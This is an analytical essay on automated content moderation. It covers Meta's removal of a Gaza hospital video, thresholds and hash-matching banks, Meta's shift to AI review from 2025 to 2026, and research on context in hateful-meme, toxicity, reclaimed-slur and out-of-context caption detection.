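A classifier labelled the hospital video as breaking the rule, and Meta's system removed it automatically. The system also rejected the user's appeal automatically, because classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the video was in breach. No person looked at the post at either stage. The appeal was unlikely to correct the mistake because it was decided on the same kind of evidence as the removal.

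People at Meta examined the video only after the Board chose the case, and they could not be sure whether it showed internal organs. They said that even if it did, the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user had shared it to raise awareness. Meta restored it with a screen, hid it from users under 18 and stopped Instagram from recommending it to adults. The Board approved of the screen but found the ban on recommendations disproportionate, given the public interest in such footage. Meta's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023) acknowledges this disagreement and announces no further action.

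The classifier's score estimated how likely the video was to break the rule as written, which depends on what is visible in the frames. The classifier was apparently overconfident even about this, since Meta's staff could not settle the question. But even if the organs had been plainly visible and the score had been 0.99, the right outcome would still have been a warning screen, because of the purpose stated in the caption. Meta's appeal system treated near-certainty that the video broke the rule as near-certainty that it should come down.

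The caption was part of the post, so a system could in principle have used it, but the Board does not report whether the classifier received it. Reading the caption might not have changed the outcome. The correct response was a warning screen, and Meta's systems did not appear able to add one to a graphic video on the ground that the user was condemning the violence. It was also unclear whether they could send such a post to a person for review.

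Meta had already built something similar for another subject. One of its classifiers had removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms because it showed nipples, although the image had "Breast Cancer" written at the top in Portuguese. Meta then made Instagram better at recognising such text. According to the Oversight Board, over 30 days in early 2023 this change helped send to human review 2,500 posts that Meta would previously have removed. Condemnation of violence is harder to recognise than the name of a disease, and people who approve of the violence can fake it. But mistakes do less harm when a system only chooses posts for human review than when it removes them.

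### What a lower threshold does

Meta lowered its thresholds because of an exceptional surge in violent content after the attack. The change made forbidden material less likely to stay up where classifiers would otherwise have missed it or where there were too few human reviewers. Meta accepted that it would also remove more posts that broke no rule, and said it was prioritizing safety.

Suppose people post 10,000 videos from a war, and 1,000 of them break the rule on organs. Suppose also that the classifier is well calibrated, so 95% of the videos that score above 0.9 break the rule, as do 65% of those that score between 0.5 and 0.9. Finally, suppose that at every score, 40% of the rule-breaking videos come from people documenting abuse, and that these should stay up behind a warning screen.

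| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 500 | 1,100 |
| Wrongly removed, by the written rule | 25 | 235 |
| Wrongly left up, by the written rule | 525 | 135 |
| Wrongly removed, if purpose counts | 215 | 581 |
| Wrongly left up, if purpose counts | 315 | 81 |

The lower threshold reduces the total number of errors from 550 to 370 under the written rule, but increases it from 530 to 662 if purpose counts. In that case, 234 of the 600 additional videos it removes should go and 366 should stay. A company could still defend the lower threshold, but only if it believed that leaving up a forbidden video does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as removing a permitted one. If the company checked its classifier only against the written rule, it would not know that it faced this choice.

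The 40% figure can also change quickly. The Board points out that during a war, people share more graphic footage to document abuses. The proportion of graphic videos that should stay up may therefore be highest when a company is most tempted to remove more of them.

The Board accepted that a crisis can justify exceptional temporary measures, including tighter limits on expression. But it rejected safety as a reason to err towards removing graphic footage that people post to expose or condemn possible war crimes, because losing that information can endanger people on the ground. It also distinguished the circumstances of the hospital video from those of the first days of the war, when attackers used social media to broadcast their own atrocities. By November, few journalists could get into Gaza and internet connections there kept failing, so ordinary people's videos mattered more.

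These are good reasons to treat the two kinds of footage differently, but a threshold can't separate videos that have the same score. Warning screens would partly solve this. If a system put a screen on videos scoring between 0.5 and 0.9 instead of removing them, both the witnesses' videos and the propaganda would stay up, but nobody would see the propaganda by accident.

Lowering the threshold may not have caused this removal. The Board suggests only that the change may have made the problem worse, and a score high enough to trigger automatic rejection of the appeal might have exceeded the old threshold too.

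### How matching banks copy a decision

Meta keeps banks of images and videos that reviewers have already assessed, so it does not judge every copy of a video afresh. Software converts each image or video into a string of data called a hash. When the hash of a post matches one in a bank, the system takes the action Meta has chosen for that bank, such as deleting the post, adding a warning screen or leaving it alone. Meta checks only new uploads against some banks, and checks both new uploads and existing posts against others.

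Matching detects whether two files are the same or nearly the same, and the label comes from the people who stored the first one. This works well for child sexual abuse images, which no caption could make acceptable. But if a reviewer adds a war video to the database because someone posted it to praise the violence, the system will also remove the copies that witnesses and journalists post.

A bank also spreads plain mistakes, as the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) decision shows. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon resembling the national police crest. It showed three officers with raised batons beating a person on the ground. Meta's reviewers wrongly added the image to a bank for criminal organisations, and in January 2022 Meta's system matched the post to the bank and deleted it. Only three people had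 viewed the post, and nobody had reported it.

When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal but changed the reason from its rule on dangerous organisations to its rule on incitement. It later admitted that both decisions were wrong. Meta had also removed other people's copies of the same cartoon. Of the 215 people who appealed, 210 (98%) won. Since the image was acceptable in every case, the five failed appeals were further human errors, presumably including this user's.

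Meta had two safeguards against such a mistake. Two reviewers had to agree before an image of this kind entered the bank, so either both were wrong or the check failed. Meta also had an alarm for stored images that led to many successful appeals, and it alerted the engineering team around the time the user's post was removed. The cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case. As with the analyst's note about the school in Minab, the organisation already had the correct information, but it had not reached the record that the automated system used.

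The successful appeals probably represent a small part of the damage, because many people never appeal. Meta gave the Board the total number of removals but barred it from publishing the figure, saying it did not accurately reflect the quality of the system. In its response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (2023), Meta said that more teams would adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against a stored item after a small number of successful appeals, until someone has reviewed it again. Meta declined to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that figures for one part of a larger system could mislead.

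The circuit breaker is a sensible remedy for an image like the cartoon, which is innocent wherever it appears, but it suits war footage less well. If witnesses win their appeals and people praising the violence lose theirs, the right response is to stop relying on the match and judge each post separately.

Mistakes can also spread between companies. CDT (2022) notes that Meta takes part in a shared database of hashes run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. CJR reported in 2019 that the exact criteria for classifying a video as terrorist were unknown.

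During the Gaza war, Meta used banks both to remove videos and to keep them up. When its specialist teams judged that a video broke the rules, a bank removed the matching copies. Meta withheld the usual penalties for these removals so that people would not lose their accounts. After restoring the hospital post, it added the video to a different bank to keep identical copies up behind a warning screen. This protects other witnesses, but it may also keep up a copy whose caption mocks the dead, which Meta's rules forbid, unless another system or a user's report catches it.

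Judging a war video well enough to apply the decision to its copies takes time and knowledge. In October 2022, Meta's security staff were following the conflict between Armenia and Azerbaijan when they saw a video on Twitter of Azerbaijani soldiers mistreating Armenian prisoners. They found the same video on Facebook, in a post with fewer than 100 views. Meta's rules forbid showing the faces of prisoners of war, even to condemn their treatment. Only specialist teams can make a public-interest exception, and they made one within two days. According to the Oversight Board's *Armenian prisoners of war video* (2023), the teams drew on facts from outside the post, including their knowledge of the conflict. Meta also set a bank to put a warning screen on the video and its copies, but technical and human errors stopped it from working, and staff had to add the screen by hand about a month later.

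In both cases, the video ended up online behind a warning screen. The Armenian post reached that outcome because staff went looking for it, and the Palestinian one because its owner appealed to an outside body that takes very few cases. Neither process could handle more than a tiny fraction of the war videos on a platform of Meta's size.

### Thresholds and human review at Meta since 2025

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would focus its automated systems on illegal content and other serious violations, and would require much higher confidence before they removed anything. He acknowledged that Meta would miss more harmful content as a result.

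Meta has since estimated, in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong, excluding large spam attacks. It then raised thresholds, turned off some automated systems that made too many errors and required several layers of review for some removals. By the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States, and *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the total reduction there at more than 75%.

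Meta first published worldwide figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct, in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). The table shows these and the latest figures, from the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), alongside the prevalence of violent and graphic content. Prevalence is Meta's estimate of how much of what people view breaks its policy on such content. The prevalence figure for late 2025 comes from *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

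| Period | Precision on Facebook | Precision on Instagram | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | About 80–90% across Meta's platforms | (included at left) | 0.06–0.07% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | More than 90% | More than 87% | 0.19–0.20% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 91% | About 92% | 0.20–0.21% |

Prevalence tripled while precision improved, as one would expect from higher thresholds, but the thresholds explain only part of the increase. Meta attributed some of the first rise, which brought prevalence to about 0.09% in early 2025, to its work on reducing mistakes. It attributed the third-quarter rise largely to changes in how reviewers labelled the samples, and the 2026 rise to world events.

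Precision of 91% still leaves many mistakes. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta estimated that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. But people posted hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million.

These averages are also a poor measure of accuracy on war footage. Suppose one removal in a thousand concerns a video documenting abuse, and every one of those removals is wrong. Correcting them all would raise precision by a tenth of a percentage point. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people measure precision by labeling a sample of removed posts again according to the company's policies. If they apply a rule like the one on organs to the letter, they will count the removal of a witness's video as correct.

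In March 2026, Meta announced that more advanced AI systems would take over much of the reviewing over the next few years, and that it would rely less on outside contractors. Meta (2026) named "repetitive reviews of graphic content" as work better suited to technology. People would still make the most complex and serious decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promised to put AI first only where it had consistently outperformed existing methods in every test. Neither document lists appeals over a single post, like the one from Gaza, among the decisions reserved for people.

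Large language models replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review in 2025, and the company planned to exceed 90% for some kinds of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises *Financial Times* reporting. Meta says that in its tests the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations.

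Some Meta employees gave *The Guardian* a different account in November 2026, saying that the AI often misses nuance, especially outside English, and removes posts that should stay. They also said that smaller teams made mistakes harder to correct, according to Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). Both accounts could be right, because a system can make fewer mistakes on average and still do worse on Arabic war videos. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) reports that Meta has not said which languages its tests covered or what counted as a mistake.

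Complaints from users offer only a little more evidence. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 657 incidents in the first half of 2026, 514 of them on Meta's platforms, compared with 210 on those platforms in all of 2025. These are only the cases one organisation could document, and they don't show that every removal was wrong or that AI was responsible. Users reported an appeal in 296 cases, of which 98 had a documented response, and it is unclear how many of those responses came from a person.

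A language model is better suited to judging the hospital video than the 2023 classifier was, because it can consider the video and its caption together and follow a written exception for people who condemn violence. Meta would still have to write that exception into the instructions and let the system choose a warning screen. Meta also trains these models on its reviewers' past decisions. If those reviewers removed every video with visible organs, as the rule required, a model that copies them accurately will learn to ignore the caption.

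## Hateful memes and toxic comments: experiments that add or withhold context

Nobody can tell from the Al-Shifa case alone whether Meta's classifier would have judged the video better if it had also received the caption. Researchers have studied such questions with memes and online comments by showing people or models the same item with and without part of its context and comparing the answers. The results seem to conflict. Models do badly on memes when they get only the picture or only the caption, but classifiers that read a single comment have scored about as well as ones that also read the comment before it.

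### Changing one half of a meme

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) introduced a Facebook dataset of 10,000 memes, each a picture with a caption laid over it. A model has to label each meme hateful or not. The researchers wanted a test that no model could pass by using only the picture or only the caption, so annotators replaced one or the other, where possible, to make harmless versions of the hateful memes. The dataset includes these versions too.

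Sarcasm can stand in for hate in a harmless example:

| Picture | Caption | Right label |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded field | "Perfect day for a picnic" | Sarcastic |
| Sunny meadow | "Perfect day for a picnic" | Sincere |
| Flooded field | "The picnic is off" | Sincere |

A model that reads only captions has to give the first two memes the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. A model that sees only pictures likewise gets one of the two memes with flooded fields wrong. Either model could label two of the three memes correctly by always answering "sincere", but it would miss the sarcastic one.

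Of every 100 memes in the Hateful Memes test set, 40 are hateful only when the picture and caption are combined, and 10 have a picture or caption that is hateful by itself. Another 20 are harmless versions of hateful memes with a new picture, 20 are harmless versions with a new caption, and 10 are unrelated harmless memes. If the hateful original of each meme with a new picture is also in the test set, there are 20 pairs with identical captions and opposite labels. A model that sees only the caption gives both memes in a pair the same label, so it makes at least 20 errors and its accuracy can't exceed 80%. This is the limit described in the first section, with the picture as the missing context.

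Real caption-only models did much worse than that. BERT, a language model, reached 62.8% accuracy, and the better of two picture-only models reached 52.7%, where guessing gives 50%. The best 2020 model that used both the caption and the picture reached 69.5%, and trained people reached 84.7%.

The altered memes also left a shortcut for models. According to *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020), most of the hateful memes became harmless when the caption was changed to simply describe the picture. A model could learn that descriptive captions are safe without understanding the insults. It would still have to compare the caption with the picture, which the caption-only models could not do.

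### Progress since 2020

Facebook then held a competition with a harder test of 2,000 memes. The organisers added harmless versions chosen to fool one of the 2020 models, according to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020). *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020) describes an entry that came third among 3,173 participants.

Models have since come close to human performance on the original task, but only after training on the dataset. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*, reached 82.1% with a 7-billion-parameter multimodal model. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before You Judge*, reached 83.5% with a newer model of the same size.

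| Model or group | Trained on Hateful Memes? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best 2020 model | Yes | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | No | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, with a system that summarises its own experience | No | 75.8% |
| Mei and colleagues | Yes | 82.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | 83.5% |
| Trained people | Given four hours of instruction | 84.7% |

The gap between the best model and people is 1.2 percentage points, or about 12 memes in a test set of 1,000, so it could easily be due to chance.

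Xu and colleagues achieved this result partly by teaching the model background knowledge. For each training meme, a program searched Wikipedia for the events or people involved and wrote an explanation of how the picture and caption worked together. The model first learned to produce these explanations, then to give labels. Training on labels alone gave 75.6%, and learning the explanations first raised this to 81.9%. Extra practice on memes that the model was unsure about added the rest. At test time the model received only the meme, so what it learned in advance had to apply to many memes, such as what the Holocaust was, and couldn't include facts about the particular person who posted a meme.

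Some of the improvement seems to be specific to the dataset. Mei and colleagues trained another model, LLaVA, on Hateful Memes and raised its accuracy there from 57.6% to 78.7%. On HarMeme, a set of memes about COVID-19, its accuracy was 48.6% before the same training and 48.5% after. Some loss was likely because HarMeme defines harm differently, but a general gain in skill at classifying memes should have raised accuracy there too. The researchers' own method, which compares a new meme with similar labelled ones, reached 81.9% on HarMeme without retraining on it.

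Larger general models do better without such help. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested several on HarMeme's 354 test memes, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 78.8%. In earlier tests by Mei and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 67.2% on HarMeme. Their small model, which costs far less to run, scored 88.1% after training on HarMeme itself. Newer general models may have narrowed that gap.

### Labels that other people reject

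Trained annotators had an accuracy of 84.7%, which means they disagreed with about 15 of every 100 reference labels. A model that scored 95% would agree with those labels more often than people do, possibly because it had learned the original annotators' habits.

Some of the labels look wrong. *Disentangling Hate in Online Memes* (2021) found similar memes with opposite labels. *VModA* (2025) reports that annotators rechecked 489 memes from the challenge and judged 356 of the labels incorrect. That 73% error rate is unlikely to hold for the whole dataset, because the annotators behind Kiela and colleagues' human score agreed with most of the labels they saw. The 489 may be mostly disputed memes, or the two teams may have defined "hateful" differently.

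*From Recognition to Reasoning* (2025) relabelled five meme datasets under one set of rules, and between 2% and 37% of the labels changed, mainly because the original datasets had defined harm differently. The Hateful Memes rules, for example, allow attacks on famous people unless the attack targets a trait such as race or religion. A general model that hasn't learned this exception will get some memes wrong even if it interprets them correctly, which probably explains part of its low score without training.

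Test items can also leak into training data. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) reports that Harm-P, a set of memes about American politics, contained many duplicates across its training and test sets, so a model could score well on those memes by memorising them. Hateful Memes has been public since 2020, and recent general models may well have been trained on parts of it. Their scores of 63% to 65% without further training give little sign that they memorised the labels.

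### Comments with and without the one before

If a classifier is given only the text or only the image of a meme, the other half is easy to supply because it is in the same file. The context missing from an online comment is often in someone else's post. For example, whether "Great argument!" is a compliment or a sneer depends on whether it follows a careful point or an insult.

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) measured how often context changes whether people judge a comment toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people away from a discussion. Two separate groups of raters labeled 250 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, with three people in each group rating every comment. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the discussion title and the preceding comment. The two groups' labels differed for 13 comments,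 or 5.2%.

| | Toxic with context | Not toxic with context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic without context | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Not toxic without context | 9 | 230 | 239 |
| Total | 16 | 234 | 250 |

If the labels given with context are right, raters without context were 94.8% accurate but missed 9 of the 16 toxic comments. Labeling every comment harmless would have been 93.6% accurate. Context changed only 5% of the labels, but these included the labels of more than half the toxic comments, which are the ones a moderator would be looking for.

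These are small numbers, and two groups of three raters would disagree about some comments even if both saw the same thing. The direction of the changes is also uncertain, because a split at least as uneven as 9 to 4 would occur about 27% of the time if each change were equally likely to go either way. In a larger sample from Wikipedia, the difference went the same way. Raters called 1.5% of 10,000 comments toxic when they saw the context, and 0.6% of another 10,000 when they did not.

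On news sites, context had the opposite effect. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, had new raters judge 10,000 news comments with the parent comment visible, after earlier raters had judged them alone. The share of raters who found a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of the comments and rose for 9.6%. For example, "Keep the hell out" sounds hostile unless the reader knows that the previous person had asked for the title of a film with "hell out" in it. The majority label changed for about 5% of the news comments, almost the same share as on Wikipedia. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) also found that context mostly made comments seem less toxic, and attributed this to the friendly or neutral tone of the conversations. The parent can make a comment seem more or less toxic, and which happens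 more often depends on the site.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues then tested whether classifiers improve when they receive the parent comment. They trained several kinds of classifier with and without it, and scored them all against labels from raters who had seen the context. None improved consistently. The largest gains came from joining the parent comment to the comment being classified. For Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google, this raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.82, but the difference was not statistically significant.

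That result is weak evidence that context is useless to a classifier. Each test set held 2,000 comments, of which only about 30 (1.5%) were toxic. If the small sample is representative, perhaps half of those depended on context. A classifier could have learned to handle several of them without a noticeable difference in the results. The training data also contained few such examples.

### Why the average barely moves

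Both sets of results can be right, because most items in the meme dataset depend on context and few comments in a random sample do. Suppose a classifier without context labels 95% of ordinary comments correctly and gets every context-dependent one wrong. A second classifier, which is also given the parent comment, gets 40% of the context-dependent comments right, but the extra text lowers its accuracy on ordinary comments to 94%.

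| | Random sample, 5% context-dependent | Selected sample, 40% context-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the parent | 90.25% | 57.0% |
| Accuracy with the parent | 91.3% | 72.4% |
| Gain | 1.05 points | 15.4 points |

Both columns show the same classifiers. In the random sample, the first classifier scores above 90% even though it fails on every comment that needs context.

In general, let $c$ be the share of context-dependent items, $g$ the improvement on them and $h$ the loss on the rest. The change in accuracy is

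$$cg - (1-c)h,$$

which is negative whenever $c$ is below $h/(g+h)$. With the numbers above, that happens below about 2.4%. A classifier that has learned something useful about context can therefore score worse than one that ignores it. This may be one reason why earlier studies disagree. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) lists some that reported gains of 2 to 6 F1 points from conversational context, and others in which added context made no difference or did harm.

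Xenos and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. Adding the parent comment to the input had no visible effect on Perspective's average error over all 10,000 news comments. It clearly reduced the error on comments whose toxicity rating had changed by at least 20 percentage points when raters saw the parent. Perspective still did worst on the comments that depended most on context, probably because the people who labeled its training data hadn't seen any context.

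To find such comments more easily, they also trained a model to predict, from the comment alone, how much the raters' judgment would change once they saw the parent. Of 250 comments that this model picked from a pool of 2 million, 99 were context-sensitive, compared with 43 of 250 random ones. This count includes shifts in the ratings too small to change the majority label. It can thus be possible to tell from a comment's text that context is missing without knowing what that context is. "NO!!", for example, is obviously a reply to something. A platform could use such a model to decide which comments a moderator should read together with the thread.

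A good overall score obscured damage classifiers' failures on isolated buildings in the same way. Developers also have little reason to include the conversation when it improves average performance only slightly, and *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) notes that most existing systems still judge comments in isolation.

### Language models that see the conversation

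Language models can take in a parent comment, or a description of the video under discussion, without retraining. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) tested four models on 4,500 comments. Adding a short description of the video or post raised the share of toxic comments they caught by 12 percentage points on average. All four flagged "Why did they elect a sick person?" only after the description identified its subject as a Serbian politician who was struggling in an interview. Some of the 12-point gain may have come from the models flagging more comments of every kind.

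More recent models can still misread a conversation they are given. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared language models with human raters on up to 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the harmless comments that contained no form of "you" and 51% of those that contained four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". All seven models in the study had this bias to some degree.

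Replies deeper in a thread address someone more often, so Haiku made conversations appear to grow more toxic as they went on, although the human labels showed a slight decline. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two thirds of this false rise. Adding the parent comment, which shows that "you" is the person being answered, increased the false rise among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic also increased the false rise.

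People and models also reacted to the parent comment in opposite ways. Raters who judged comments alone found toxic replies 2.48 times as common after a toxic comment as after a harmless one. For raters who saw the parent, the ratio was 3.36. Haiku failed to use the parent when given it. Its ratio fell from 1.46 to 1.24, as if a rude reply looked milder next to another rude comment.

The two studies don't really conflict. A description of the video supplies a fact that the comment leaves out, such as who the "sick person" is. The parent comments in a random set of news threads mostly add nothing that changes the label, so they are more likely to distract the model. Still, Yue and Vance's results make it unsafe to assume that a longer input improves a model's judgement. This now matters in practice because Perspective shuts down at the end of 2026 and many of its users are likely to turn to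 language models.

### Tests for quotations, counter-speech and reclaimed slurs

Developers can avoid the dilution problem by writing test items for each kind of mistake. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) did this in *HateCheck* for 29 abilities that a hate speech classifier should have, which they chose after reviewing earlier research and interviewing people from civil society groups. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example of "I hate women", which a classifier should flag, and "I hate pizza", which it should not. Other tests cover counter-speech, which quotes or refers to a hateful statement to condemn it. A classifier that reacts to hateful words will flag counter-speech too. HateCheck exposed serious weaknesses in two commercial systems and in research models that were close to the best of their time.

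*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages. It dropped the tests on reclaimed slurs (insults that a group has turned into terms of pride or friendship) because most of the languages had no direct equivalents.

Counter-speech and reclaimed slurs test classifiers in different ways. In a HateCheck counter-speech item, the quoted hate speech and its condemnation are in the same sentence, so a classifier that mislabels the item had the context it needed. With a slur, the same words can be friendly from a member of the group and abusive from an outsider, and it is often impossible to tell from the text who is speaking.

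Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, gay people or women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. The systems' agreement with the community's majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For the slur against Black people, nearly every system did worse than chance. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

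About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been 59% accurate. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system beat that figure, and only when the instructions defined reclaimed and derogatory use. A similar addition raised the F1 of ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, from 0.45 to 0.64 for reclaimed uses. But the addition also lowered the model's scores for abusive posts, so it mostly made the model more lenient, much as a higher threshold would have.

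Not all of these bad results show that the systems interpret text poorly. The community members answered assuming that the author belonged to their group, but WildGuard and another system, LlamaGuard 3, can't be instructed to assume this and had to judge the text alone. WildGuard's developers also designed it for requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Larger models came close to human decisions on the simulated posts described in the first section, which stated who the user was. The systems in Chance and Chang's study are older, and current models might do better.

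### When informed raters still disagree

Even people who have all the relevant context may disagree. For *ToxiREX*, a dataset of Reddit comments in six languages, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) showed native speakers each comment within its thread and asked what it implied. The researchers examined the apparent disagreements and found that many came from defensible readings of the same words rather than careless mistakes.

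For such a comment, the limit from the first section stays below 100% even when the classifier has all the context. If 60% of well-informed people would call a comment toxic and 40% would not, any single answer contradicts at least 40% of them. The reference label also depends partly on which raters are chosen. A majority vote of five raters from that population would be "toxic" about 68% of the time, so nearly a third of such panels would label the same comment "not toxic". A classifier can therefore be marked wrong on these comments even when it has interpreted them correctly.

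Datasets often conceal how much people disagree. Kiela and colleagues sent disputed memes to experts and discarded those on which the experts also disagreed, so their human accuracy of 84.7% leaves out some of the hardest cases. Replacing human raters with language models can conceal disagreement further. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), people's agreement on whether comments were hate speech was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while nine language models agreed with one another at 0.86. But models can agree and still be wrong. The seven that Yue and Vance tested wrongly treated the word "you" as a sign of toxicity.

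Researchers can preserve disagreement among raters by recording what share chose each label, as Xenos and colleagues did, and scoring a classifier on how well it predicts that share. A platform still has to leave a comment up or take it down. If 40% of informed readers would object to either choice, more context won't resolve the disagreement, and someone has to decide whose reading the rule should follow. For reclaimed slurs, Chance and Chang relied on the judgment of members of the community that the word targets.

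## Real and fake war images with false captions: checking against outside evidence

Informed people may never agree on whether a comment is toxic, but records outside a photograph can often settle whether its caption is true, such as whether a starving child was photographed in Gaza in 2025 or in Yemen years earlier. Captions are therefore a good way to test the claim in the first section that developers can simply add the missing context to the input. Programs that search the web judge captions much better than programs given only the picture and caption, but they can only find what is already online.

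### Authentic image, correct caption, true claim

A post with a war photograph raises three questions, and the answers can differ. Is the image authentic, meaning that a camera recorded it and nobody altered what it shows? Does the caption correctly say what the picture shows, and where and when it was taken? Is the post's wider claim true?

| Post | Authentic image? | Correct caption? | True claim? |
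|---|---|---|---|
| News agency photograph of a malnourished child in Gaza, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Old photograph of a starving child in Yemen, used for a story about hunger in Gaza | Yes | No | Yes, people in Gaza were starving |
| Video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran, June 2025 | Probably not | No | Yes, an attack took place |
| Video of ruined buildings in Haifa, June 2025 | No | No | Partly, because missiles fell on Haifa but the video exaggerated the damage |

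The JC reported that the Turkish broadcaster TRT World used the Yemeni photograph in August 2025, when the photograph was almost ten years old. According to the Oversight Board's March 2026 decision *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, Israel's foreign minister shared the prison video, and forensic analysts later judged it likely to be AI-generated.

A fake-image detector checks for traces of editing or generation, so its result can show only whether an image is authentic. Even a perfect detector would classify the Yemeni photograph as genuine whether the caption named Yemen or Gaza. Researchers call genuine pictures with false captions "out of context". They are now the largest category of visual misinformation that professional fact-checkers handle, according to *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026).

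### How NewsCLIPpings pairs photographs with the wrong captions

Real examples of false captions are slow to collect, so Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021), in *NewsCLIPpings*, made artificial ones from the photographs and captions of four British and American news organisations. For each caption, a program searched for a different photograph that could pass as the right one. This could be a picture that fitted the caption's words, one with a similar caption, one of the same person at another event, or one of a similar scene elsewhere. For example, the program matched a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after Japan's earthquake and tsunami with a photograph of a highway destroyed by an earthquake in Chile.

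Random pairings of photographs and captions would have been too easy to detect. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture and a text fit together, picked the right news photograph out of five 97% of the time when the other four were random. The researchers therefore selected pairs so that CLIP scored the wrong photograph higher than the right one half of the time. The dataset has about 988,000 different pairs, and each caption appears equally often with the right photograph and a wrong one, so a program that reads only the captions can't be right more than 50% of the time.

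Luo and colleagues asked five people to judge each of 200 image-caption pairs without using a search engine. On average they judged 65.6% correctly, but they accepted 96.2% of the correct pairs and spotted only 35.0% of the false ones. CLIP, trained on the dataset, scored 66.5% on the same pairs. All five people were wrong about 31 of the 100 false pairs, and the researchers estimated that knowing who was in the picture or having other context would have settled about two thirds of those.

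### Adding evidence from the web

In *Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking*, Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz (2021) gave a classifier evidence from the web to check image-caption pairs against. Their program ran a reverse image search, which finds web pages containing the same picture, and collected the captions and titles on those pages. It also searched for the caption and collected the pictures that came up. A neural network then compared the original caption with the collected captions, and the original picture with the collected pictures. The final score also included CLIP's assessment of the original pair.

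Accuracy on the NewsCLIPpings test set rose from 66.1% for CLIP alone to 84.7%. The web evidence also helped people. Eight workers who received it for 100 pairs were right 81.0% of the time and spotted 79.5% of the false pairs, while the program scored 80% on the same pairs. The earlier study used different people and pairs, but that can hardly explain why the share of false pairs spotted more than doubled.

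If the search returned the original article for every correct pair, the program could learn to look for an exact copy. To prevent this, Abdelnabi and colleagues removed copies from the same website as the original. This lowered the accuracy of an early version from 84.2% to 80.3%, so most of the benefit of searching remained.

### Artificial pairs and real deception

A much simpler program later did even better, which is worrying because it measured only similarity and did not check whether the caption was true. In *Similarity over Factuality*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) reduced each example to six numbers measuring how similar the picture, the caption and the web evidence were to one another. A small network given only these numbers scored 90.0% on NewsCLIPpings. It scored 80.7% when given only the similarity between the picture and its caption, without any web evidence.

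The photographs come from popular news sites, so a search for a correct pair often finds the same article or a closely related one, while a search for a false pair tends to find unrelated material. High similarity to the search results is a good sign that an artificial pair is correct, so the network did not need to check names, dates or places.

Real-world false captions often break this rule, because they fit the picture closely and change one important detail, such as the year. On VERITE, a set of 1,000 annotated examples, the network caught only 12.4% of the 338 pictures with such captions. These captions typically matched the text on the web more closely than true captions did.

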